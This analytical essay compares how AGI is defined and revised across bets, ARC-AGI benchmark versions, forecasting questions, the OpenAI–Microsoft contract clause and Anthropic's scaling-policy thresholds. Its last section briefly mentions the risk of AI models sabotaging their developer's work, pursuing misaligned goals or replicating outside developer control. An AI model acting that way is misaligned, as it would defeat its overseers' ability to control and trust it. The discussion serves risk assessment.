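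Marcus was right that Huang's post contained nothing anyone could check. On the DeepMind scale, "AGI has arrived" has been true since 2023 if it means Emerging AGI, but if it means Competent AGI, someone would have to show that Astra qualifies, and Huang didn't try. Nvidia profits when customers believe that more chips will bring more intelligence, which is another reason to ask for evidence.

*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economists' view that real interest rates should reflect it if AI were about to cause explosive growth, and explains why the market didn't react. Interest rates are a reasonable check on forecasts of explosive growth but only indirect evidence about AGI, since investors could reject those forecasts and still think that Astra matches a skilled adult. The Next Web contrasted Huang's post with a call on the same day from OpenAI's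 chief scientist for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. The two positions are compatible, since someone who believed that AGI had arrived might want a slowdown for that reason.

### Did Marcus move the goalposts?

Forrester objected that Marcus had helped develop *A Definition of AGI*, as one of its 33 authors, but "then shifted the debate" to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which seemed closer to superintelligence.

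Marcus made the bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, about ten months before *A Definition of AGI* appeared. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

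The charge also assumes that Astra had met the published definition or was about to, which nobody had shown. GPT-5 had scored 57% and Astra had no score, so Marcus could have relied on the definition and still said that the case for AGI was unproven.

Forrester has a stronger case about the difficulty of the tasks. According to the bet's introduction, its criteria came from essays on AGI and on "intelligence on par with leading humans", which is a higher standard than matching a well-educated adult. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's post objected that tasks 7, 8 and 9 require writing worthy of a Pulitzer Prize or an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, which few people could manage. Another commenter thought the two writing tasks might be feasible. A system that did everything except those three would complete seven tasks and lose the bet, but that loss wouldn't show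 that AGI hadn't arrived.

An earlier list is better evidence of a rising bar. In 2022 Marcus proposed five tasks, such as understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a system had to succeed in at least three, according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). By the end of 2024 the pass mark was eight out of ten, and the list included work at the level of prizewinners. However, a bet about leading humans is not a definition of AGI, so the change counts against Marcus only when he uses the bet to judge claims about AGI, as he did in September. He wrote then that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and if that is correct, a lower pass mark wouldn't have changed the verdict.

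Marcus does not seem to have answered Forrester directly, but he generally thinks the other side is redefining AGI. In another 2026 article, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he argues that recent claims of success depend on changing what AGI has historically meant and confuse performance on individual tasks with intelligence as a whole. This criticism is fair when someone drops the requirement of generality, but the historical claim is less convincing because people have used the term for very different levels of ability. He could answer Forrester's charge more fully by scoring Astra under the definition he signed as well as on the bet.

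Forrester declared that AGI had arrived because Astra met the first stage of its criteria, "competent AGI". To its credit, Forrester had published those criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra. But the first stage falls short of Forrester's own definition of AGI, which is software that acts autonomously "across domains" by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. A stage-one system only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision. By Forrester's own account, Astra is barely over the threshold for two of the three abilities in that definition, and it loses what it learns at the end of a session. Stage one is also far easier to reach than DeepMind's Competent AGI, despite the shared name.

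### Judging the definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI), a way to compare definitions before anyone uses them to settle such disputes. The framework scores a definition on five criteria for how well it would work as a public standard. It also audits who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result and who may revise it.

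A trial of this framework on five families of definitions produced the split verdict described earlier on the claim that AI already outperforms a well-educated adult. Only the family that measures task performance supported the claim, and three others did not. The result for the economic family was undetermined without evidence that AI was replacing labour. A sixth position holds that AGI is too poorly defined for a yes-or-no answer.

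Aguilera Briones acknowledges that one person chose the definitions, did all the scoring and ran the demonstration, and calls for independent scorers and outside cases. The scores are therefore best read as an example of the method. The main result was also fairly predictable, because a claim about many tasks will do best under definitions based on the number of tasks. The audit seems more useful, since others can check many of the facts it requires. Here is how some of its questions apply to the standards in the September dispute.

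| Standard | Who wrote it | Who decides whether a system meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Researchers at a company that builds AI systems | The authors rated the examples themselves; there is no agreed test |
| *A Definition of AGI* | 33 authors from universities, companies and non-profits | Anyone, by hand |
| The Marcus–Brundage bet | A critic and a believer in rapid progress | A panel of judges |
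| Forrester's stages | A firm that sells advice about AI | Forrester |

Huang's claim isn't in the table because he named no standard. The bet has the hardest tasks of the four, and it may also be the hardest to revise opportunistically, because both bettors would have to agree to a change and they have money on opposite results.

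## ARC-AGI and forecasting questions, where each version keeps its own record

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a headline score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. This is the third version of a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. ARC Prize, the non-profit he co-founded, releases a harder version when AI systems get near the top of the current one. It numbers the versions and keeps scoring new models on the old ones, so a new version doesn't replace the earlier standard. In forecasting questions and public bets, by contrast, the wording is fixed at the start and meant to stay the same.

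### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He doesn't measure skill alone, because a developer can raise it by adding training data or programming the skill in directly. Suppose two people with the same starting knowledge learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, one after ten hands and the other after ten thousand. They are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

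On this view, an AGI is a system that can learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently. Aguilera Briones points out that DeepMind's levels measure task performance, which is a different quantity, so the two can't be treated as rival estimates of the same thing.

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The rules depend only on basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, and every task is different, so neither specialist knowledge nor memorised answers should help.

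### Three versions in seven years

The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids, but its tasks required several steps of reasoning or involved several interacting rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 seconds on one from the first version. The stated purpose of ARC-AGI-2 was to test how well AI reasoning handled more complexity.

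ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was the first major change of format. Its 135 games come with no instructions or stated goals. ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. One was that fixed puzzles test only whether a system can infer a rule from examples, while an independent agent must also explore, choose goals and plan. The other was that developers might have trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether deliberately or not. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the numbering or named the test. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that contributed to its score.

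The new version also scores efficiency directly. If *h* is the number of actions that a typical successful player took to complete a level on first meeting it, and *a* is the number the AI took, the AI's score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²,

up to a cap. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, since a player can sometimes finish the first by luck.

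| Version | Date | Best AI score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | about 20% | 98% |
| | December 2024 | 87.5% | |
| | November 2026 | 98.5% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | 54% | At least two people solved each task |
| | July 2026 | 92.5% | |
| | November 2026 | 95.8% | |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | 0.5% | At least two people solved each game |
| | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
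| | September 2026 | 62.7% | |
| | November 2026 | 81.2% | |
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's setup | September 2026 | 99.9% | At least two people solved each game |
| | November 2026 | 100% | |

Most of the 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports the 54%, scored by a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. The best commercial model without such additions, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at the time. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The competition and the leaderboard use different hidden tasks and spending limits, so small differences between their scores mean little.

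ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the tasks in versions 2 and 3, which is easy to misread as a typical person's score. For version 2, it means that at least two people solved at least part of each task within two attempts. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* says its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 hidden tasks used for the leaderboard. For version 3, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the 25 public games. In total, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

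The headline contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI compared a whole panel's success with a single model's efficiency. In *momom2's Shortform*, a reader of the paper called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen a measure to get the result they wanted. That goes too far, since ARC Prize published the formula and squaring the ratio has a sensible purpose, to penalise blind trial and error. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the AI formula, which is far below 100% but still far above any model's score in March.

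### A change of setup is a change of rule

A model playing ARC-AGI-3 chooses one action at a time, so what it remembers between actions depends on the software around it. In ARC Prize's standard setup, every model gets the same short prompt, and only the reply it writes, not its private reasoning, carries over to the next turn. Once the record passes 175,000 characters, the software drops the oldest messages.

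In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* objected that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game from scratch on every turn. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarise long conversations. When it switched on those two features, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoided settings specific to one provider to keep comparisons fair.

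In September, ARC Prize began reporting results from both setups, so Astra has two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The higher score came from a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's memory features, according to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The setup affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best result without it.

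In the standard setup, a model has to learn a game while writing down everything it will need later, whereas with the adapter it can use the memory its developer designed. Changing the setup therefore changes what a system must do to pass, even though the games and the formula stay the same. People who compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the hidden games were comparing results from different setups. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site had made this comparison itself and gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%. About 37 of the 92 percentage points of apparent progress came from the change of setup.

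OpenAI has a commercial interest in which rule is judged to fit Chollet's construct better, but its argument is good. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, so a comparison with people should probably let a model do the same. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to cope with the minimal setup. That setup also remains the better choice for comparing different companies' models.

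The case against software written for the games themselves is stronger. ARC Prize tested one such system, from Duke University, with Claude Opus 4.6. The system raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The programmers had evidently supplied some of the intelligence. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 99% on the public games without changing the underlying models. This objection doesn't apply to the provider adapter, which contains no strategies for the games.

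By publishing both scores, ARC Prize let readers see the effect of the rule change. But its *Results* table has a single ARC-AGI-3 column that doesn't name the setup. The column lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Faisal reports that the model scored 49.8% in the standard setup. The same column lists Sol's score of 7.78%, which is from the standard setup. ARC Prize's testing policy also limits each run on the hidden games to $10,000, but every Astra run it reported cost more than $17,000, as ARC Prize disclosed.

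### The charge of moving the goalposts

ARC Prize accepts part of the criticism. Its paper calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target", and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as designed to be easy for humans and hard for AI. A designer who follows that rule will drop a type of task because AI has learned to do it. Systems are also reaching high scores sooner with each version. It took about five years for a system to pass 85% on the first, about fifteen months on the second, and less than six months on the third if we count the adapter.

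There was no promised verdict for anyone to avoid by changing the test, which is the other half of the charge. When o3 did well on version 1, Chollet said that passing it would not amount to AGI. ARC Prize also had a reason to release new versions that would hold even if every model were failing. Testing a commercial model means sending it the hidden tasks, which may gradually leak, and a new version roughly once a year replaces them with fresh ones.

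The old results also remain available. In November 2026, ARC Prize tested Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small on all three versions. It scored 96.5% on version 1, 81.7% on version 2 and 2.55% on version 3. Someone who thinks version 1 was the right test can still use it, and everyone can see how much the assessment of a model depends on the version.

ARC Prize has also made the test's scoring more lenient. In April 2026 it found that its baseline for version 3, the second-best human player on each level, gave too much weight to luck. It switched to the median successful player and raised the cap on each level's score. ARC Prize announced both changes, gave its reasons, and said they raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

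The prize money is a better example of a moved goalpost. The 2024 competition offered a grand prize for reaching 85% on version 1. The 2025 competition kept the 85% threshold but applied it to version 2, so a team close to winning under the old rule had to start on a harder test. OpenAI's o3 could not have claimed the prize in any case, because winners had to publish their code. ARC Prize kept version 2 for another year, and in December 2026 it announced that four teams had passed 85%, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%.

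ARC Prize's statements about AGI are less even-handed than its scoring. In April, when it released its data on human players, it wrote that "we do not yet have AGI" and called the dataset "the receipt". Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* shows how at least one outlet understood the launch. Five months later Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its position is consistent if an AGI must be able to pass the test but other systems might pass it too. However, ARC Prize had used the gap in scores as evidence that AGI was absent, and in the adapter setup that gap had closed. Its co-founder Mike Knoop now said that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", a weaker claim than the one in April.

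ARC Prize has some interest in continuing to release new versions, since designing them is much of its work. AI companies help fund it and benefit from high scores. These interests conflict. A panel of outside academics reviews the methods, but not each result.

### Could the stopping rule ever be met?

Chollet's condition for ending the series is that it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In December 2024 he wrote that this is how we will know AGI has arrived. The Decoder quotes ARC Prize making the same point when it previewed version 3: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI". Chollet published the rule alongside o3's results, too late for it to count as an advance commitment about version 1. But it was public before versions 2 and 3 were released, and both releases were consistent with it.

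Nobody can observe that something is impossible to create. One new task can show that the gap remains, but failing to find one might only mean that the designers ran out of ideas. To make the rule testable, ARC Prize would have to say who will look for new tasks, for how long, and how many they must find. It could, for example, promise to declare the gap closed if its own designers spent a year looking and found fewer than 50 new games that most people could finish and the best AI could not.

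"Easy for people" also needs a stricter meaning. Version 3 accepted a game if at least two of ten testers completed it. Suppose only one person in five can complete a certain game. The chance that at least two of ten will do so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62.

A game that 80% of people fail would pass the easiness test more often than not. This didn't affect the verdict in March 2026, when AI failed almost everything, including the public game that all ten testers completed. It will matter once the only games AI still fails are ones that most people fail too.

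ARC-AGI-4 may raise that problem soon. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027 and to target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. AI's failure on these tasks will show that Chollet's gap is still open if most people can come up with the ideas required. But if only unusually creative people can, a low AI score won't be evidence about his rule, and ARC Prize will have started to measure something else under the same name.

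### Questions and bets with fixed terms

Forecasters have a good reason not to revise their criteria: if the definition of AGI changes after people have predicted when it will arrive, nobody can tell whose prediction was right. The choice of definition can also shift a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues also complain that the field has no resolved forecasts with which to check anyone's record.

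The forecasting site Metaculus opened a question in 2020 about when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI system. To count, one system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
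- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to do things like explain its reasoning on an exam question. These were reasonable tests in 2020, and much more specific than "human-level". But the Loebner Prize ended that year, so someone now has to judge what would have won it. The exam rule has aged even worse. Its limit on training data was meant to prevent memorisation, but developers now train models on huge collections of web text, which probably include more than ten SAT exams. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture. A model that can do that could still fail the Metaculus criterion because of its training data. Developers also have little reason to spend money on the Atari test.

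Metaculus could clarify the wording, for instance by accepting a newer Turing test as equivalent to Loebner's. Each clarification would make the question more sensible but would change what earlier forecasters had been predicting. The site also has a separate, stricter question that includes a robotics task, and adding a separate question leaves the first one's record intact. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on the weak and strong versions have shortened from about 50 years to about five. Most of that is probably a response to better AI, but people forecasting the weak question also have to guess how strictly Metaculus will read a rule about exam papers, and revising that guess would also change their forecast.

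Bets have the same problem on a smaller scale. The bet between Marcus and Brundage is still running, but an earlier one has finished. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader named Vitor $100 that image generators would soon be able to combine several details correctly. They agreed on five prompts, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, an AI could get every detail right for three of the five prompts, with ten attempts at each.

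Alexander declared victory after three months, using Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so the prompts used robots instead. Readers disputed the result, and Alexander withdrew his claim, so the fixed terms did keep him from winning with robots. In 2025 he announced that OpenAI's GPT-4o had met the terms before the deadline. Vitor had doubted that such systems could grasp the meaning of a scene without an internal model of the world, and five correct pictures can't settle that question.

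## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Like the bettors, OpenAI and Microsoft had money at stake in the arrival of AGI. The bettors kept the criteria they had agreed on, but the two companies rewrote their terms three times between 2019 and 2026. Their original contract gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology and let OpenAI limit those rights by declaring that it had built AGI.

| Agreement | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What the revision changed |
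|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Almost the same wording as OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI's board | |
| 2023, as reported | The ability to make about $100 billion for early investors, probably on top of the earlier wording | OpenAI | The test, and perhaps the construct |
| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI, then an expert panel | The judge and the consequences |
| April 2026 | No mention of AGI | Nobody | The consequences |

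### What the Charter leaves open

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 and still defines AGI there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages.

The answer can also depend on prices. Suppose people do work worth $100, and AI learns to do $60 of it better than they can. It now outperforms them at most economically valuable work. Competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%, to $6. The AI is as capable as before, but it outperforms people at only $6 of work out of $46, or 13%. An assessor would have to choose which date's prices to use, and the Charter doesn't specify one.

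People also paraphrase the definition in ways that change it. *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 post by company founders Brockman and Sutskever, uses the phrase "automated systems", which could include software that needs close supervision. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's definition as covering only cognitive tasks and requiring a system to do them at least as well as a human, which leaves out physical work and changes "outperform" to "match".

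The 2019 contract with Microsoft became public as an exhibit in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company. The contract refers to "a highly autonomous system", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, while the Charter refers to "systems". A collection of specialised programs might therefore satisfy the Charter even if no single program satisfied the contract. This difference matters little in a mission statement, but lawyers could argue over it for years once billions of dollars depend on it.

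### A power for OpenAI's board

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and provided computing infrastructure in return for access to the company's technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. This suited OpenAI as a non-profit that had promised in its Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

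Under the contract, an early declaration of AGI would have favored OpenAI by letting it keep its most valuable technology, while a late one would have favored Microsoft. But OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money and computers, so a declaration could have hurt it badly. The board's power to declare AGI was probably more useful as a threat than if the board had used it. Fortune describes this power as a possible source of leverage and says that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

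Musk had the opposite worry. His complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces, suggested that OpenAI had already developed AGI and objected that the board had made no such finding, which let Microsoft keep its access. The definition was so loose that the board could have defended either conclusion.

### The $100 billion criterion

In December 2024, The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to a summary of the report quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), under the agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, or about $100 billion.

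It is not certain whether the profit criterion replaced the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition, and Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* also mentions both criteria. If they are right, the companies kept the construct and added a second test. If profit replaced the older definition, they changed the construct to a financial milestone.

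Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. The oil company Saudi Aramco made more than $100 billion in 2022, and a company with a real AGI might earn little if its rivals sold something similar for less. The figure makes more sense as a payment term. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit, so the new test would have protected Microsoft's rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors in full. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports a goal of similar size in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which fits this reading.

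The change favoured Microsoft. OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, so it would have struggled to justify declaring AGI early. But because the criterion was the "ability" to earn $100 billion in profits, OpenAI could have argued that a new model met it by forecasting those profits, long before its accounts showed any. Headlines that shortened the criterion to "$100 billion in profits" left out the word "ability".

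Outsiders could not be sure what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI declared AGI. The Information reported that OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access, but according to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030 regardless.

OpenAI and Microsoft could define AGI however they liked in their contract, and Microsoft had good commercial reasons to want a numerical test. But OpenAI kept using the same term in public, so anyone who read its Charter in 2024 would have thought that its obligations to Microsoft changed when machines could outperform people at most work. Those readers learned about the profit test from a leak, more than a year after the companies had agreed on it.

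### An outside panel

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business and needed Microsoft's approval. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not finished the restructuring by the end of the year. On 28 October, the two companies jointly announced an agreement that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025).

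They also reduced what depended on the verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. A verified declaration would still end three things:

- the revenue that OpenAI shared with Microsoft;
- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other software developers through its cloud service, Azure;
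- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

OpenAI therefore still gained from an early declaration, although Microsoft had less to lose than before. Slashdot's summary puts the revenue share at 20%. That share of the $4 billion in revenue OpenAI projected for 2024 would be $800 million, and the amount would grow with OpenAI's sales.

The panel would verify AGI only "once AGI is declared by OpenAI". It therefore protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but it protected nobody if OpenAI declared AGI too late or, as Musk had alleged, built it and said nothing.

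The announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or what definition they would apply. TechRadar noted that it contained little beyond the promise of verification. In February 2026, according to Willison, the companies issued another joint statement saying that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same". They did not say what it was. It might have been the 2019 wording, the profit test or something they had written in October.

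An independent panel solves one problem, since its members should have no financial interest in the answer. Companies often ask an outside accountant to settle a dispute over the price of an acquisition for the same reason. But a second accountant would usually reach a similar figure because accountants share detailed standards, which experts on AGI lack. The academic scales might have given the panel a starting point, but they too lack an agreed test.

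Suppose a panel of five members, drawn at random from qualified experts, decides by majority vote whether a system meets the definition. If 95% of all experts would say that it does, the panel will reach that verdict about 99.9% of the time. If only 60% would say so, the panel will reach it about 68% of the time, and two panels drawn separately will reach opposite verdicts in 43% of cases, even with identical evidence. Discussion among the members might help, but it can't settle whether "most" work means most jobs or most wages.

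A panel works well when the answer is obvious. It could have stopped OpenAI from declaring a weak chatbot to be AGI, but OpenAI would be unlikely to submit such a weak case. In a close case, the result would depend heavily on who picked the members, and two companies with opposed interests might fight over appointments as hard as they had fought over the definition. Outside reviews of safety thresholds can have the same problem.

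The panel would have been more useful if the companies had published a list of tasks, a comparison group and a pass mark in advance. But much of its job would then have been checking results, and the choice of judge would have mattered less.

### The clause disappears

The companies replaced these terms after six months. OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment on 27 April under which it will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a cap. GeekWire, citing The Information, gives the cap as $38 billion. If the share is still 20%, OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

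Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. They are probably right, but the announcement doesn't mention AGI or the research methods, so it leaves open whether Microsoft's access to those methods still depends on the panel.

This fix was commercially better than the previous two. The companies now rely on a date and a dollar cap instead of a disputed word, and anyone can check whether OpenAI has reached them. Under the published terms, neither company now gains contractually from an early or late declaration of AGI. But the clause no longer serves its original purpose, which was to reserve AGI for OpenAI's non-profit mission. Since October 2025, Microsoft has had rights to any AGI that OpenAI builds by 2032.

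On 3 September 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares "AGI Era" With Astra Launch*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a briefing about GPT-6 Astra that in his own view the company now had AGI. His closing words were "Welcome to the AGI era". A year earlier, a similar statement would have raised the question of whether OpenAI was invoking the AGI clause in its contract with Microsoft. By September 2026, it could help sell Astra without Microsoft losing its revenue share. The clause may have kept OpenAI's leaders quiet, but Brockman may instead have changed his mind because Astra was much more capable than anything OpenAI had released in 2025.

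### Five levels and a word out of favour

OpenAI had meanwhile tried a different yardstick. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff a ladder of five levels:

1. chatbots, which can hold a conversation;
2. reasoners, which solve problems at a human level;
3. agents, which can act on a user's behalf;
4. innovators, which can help to invent things;
5. organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

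OpenAI placed itself on the first level and close to the second. No contractual rights depended on the scale, so it was purely descriptive. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on it. None of the five levels is called AGI. A level 5 system would presumably meet the Charter's definition, but a level 3 or 4 system might too, depending on how much work it could do.

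The ladder describes AI's progress in ordinary words, so it is easy to explain. It gives no percentages or comparison group, and it assumes that abilities arrive in a particular order. A model that proves an open conjecture in mathematics could arguably count as an innovator, even if it is still a poor agent at tasks such as hiring a builder.

In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", although the company's contract with Microsoft still depended on it. He said that different companies and people defined AGI differently, and that the nature of work kept changing. Both points are true however close OpenAI was to AGI, so they look like a principled reason to give up the word. Yet two months later the companies signed a new contract that also depended on AGI. If the term was too vague to use in an interview, it was also too vague for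 a contract that decided who received billions of dollars.

Dropping the term "AGI" can be more candid than redefining it. The 2023 agreement gave the term a new meaning, while outsiders went on assuming the old one. A company that stops using the term avoids misleading people in this way, and it can no longer claim to have achieved AGI by weakening the definition.

However, a company can also drop a term to escape a promise. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of when this might apply. Nobody can estimate that chance without deciding what would count as success. To drop the term "AGI" candidly, OpenAI would have to say what now triggers the commitment, or admit that it has withdrawn it. Even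 a new definition that suited OpenAI would give critics something to hold the company to.

OpenAI's leaders did neither consistently. OpenAI kept the definition in its Charter, Altman questioned the term, and Brockman later used it to launch a product. The April 2026 amendment is the clearest case of OpenAI doing without the term, though the company left readers to infer that the clause had been removed.

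## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has kept a definition about as hard as the one OpenAI and Microsoft dropped. It describes the point at which AI takes over or greatly speeds up AI research, and Anthropic has changed its wording five times since 2023. The company singles out this ability because faster AI research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. In November 2026, four months after the latest change, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold.

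| Version | Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | A model that can replicate itself and adapt without human help |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower level: full automation of entry-level AI research. Upper level: dramatic acceleration of progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
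| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or progress at twice the pace expected without AI's help |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in April, but the pace must also be twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped much |

### From self-replication to research ability

Anthropic's first policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that reached a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to copy itself, acquire resources and get around obstacles on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it leads to more tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but doesn't automatically require them. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had chosen self-replication to have some threshold in place while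 it learned more about the threats, and it no longer believed that the ability, at the level it first considered, called for ASL-3. The change loosened the policy, but Anthropic justified it with a claim about danger that others can dispute with evidence.

The same version added the first threshold for AI research. Anthropic argued that rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks, and that automated AI research might be an early sign of automated research in other fields. This also changed what was being measured. Self-replication concerns whether a model could keep running outside its developer's control, while research ability concerns how much it can do for its developer. Neither ability requires the other, since simple computer worms copy themselves without being able to do research, and a model confined to a company's servers could still speed up research there.

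This version also introduced the rule that Anthropic must show that each model is sufficiently far from a threshold. The rule replaced tests fixed in advance, which might miss new risks or raise false alarms.

Anthropic split the research threshold in March 2025 to clarify which abilities would need more than ASL-3. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covered entry-level research. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. The company wrote in May 2025 that the danger at this level generally came from AI systems sabotaging its work from inside rather than from theft of the model.

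### The entry-level test disappears

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had given a similar warning about the previous model, Opus 4.5, and had promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report on the day of the announcement. Anthropic was therefore already doing much of what crossing the threshold would have required, without saying that a model had crossed it.

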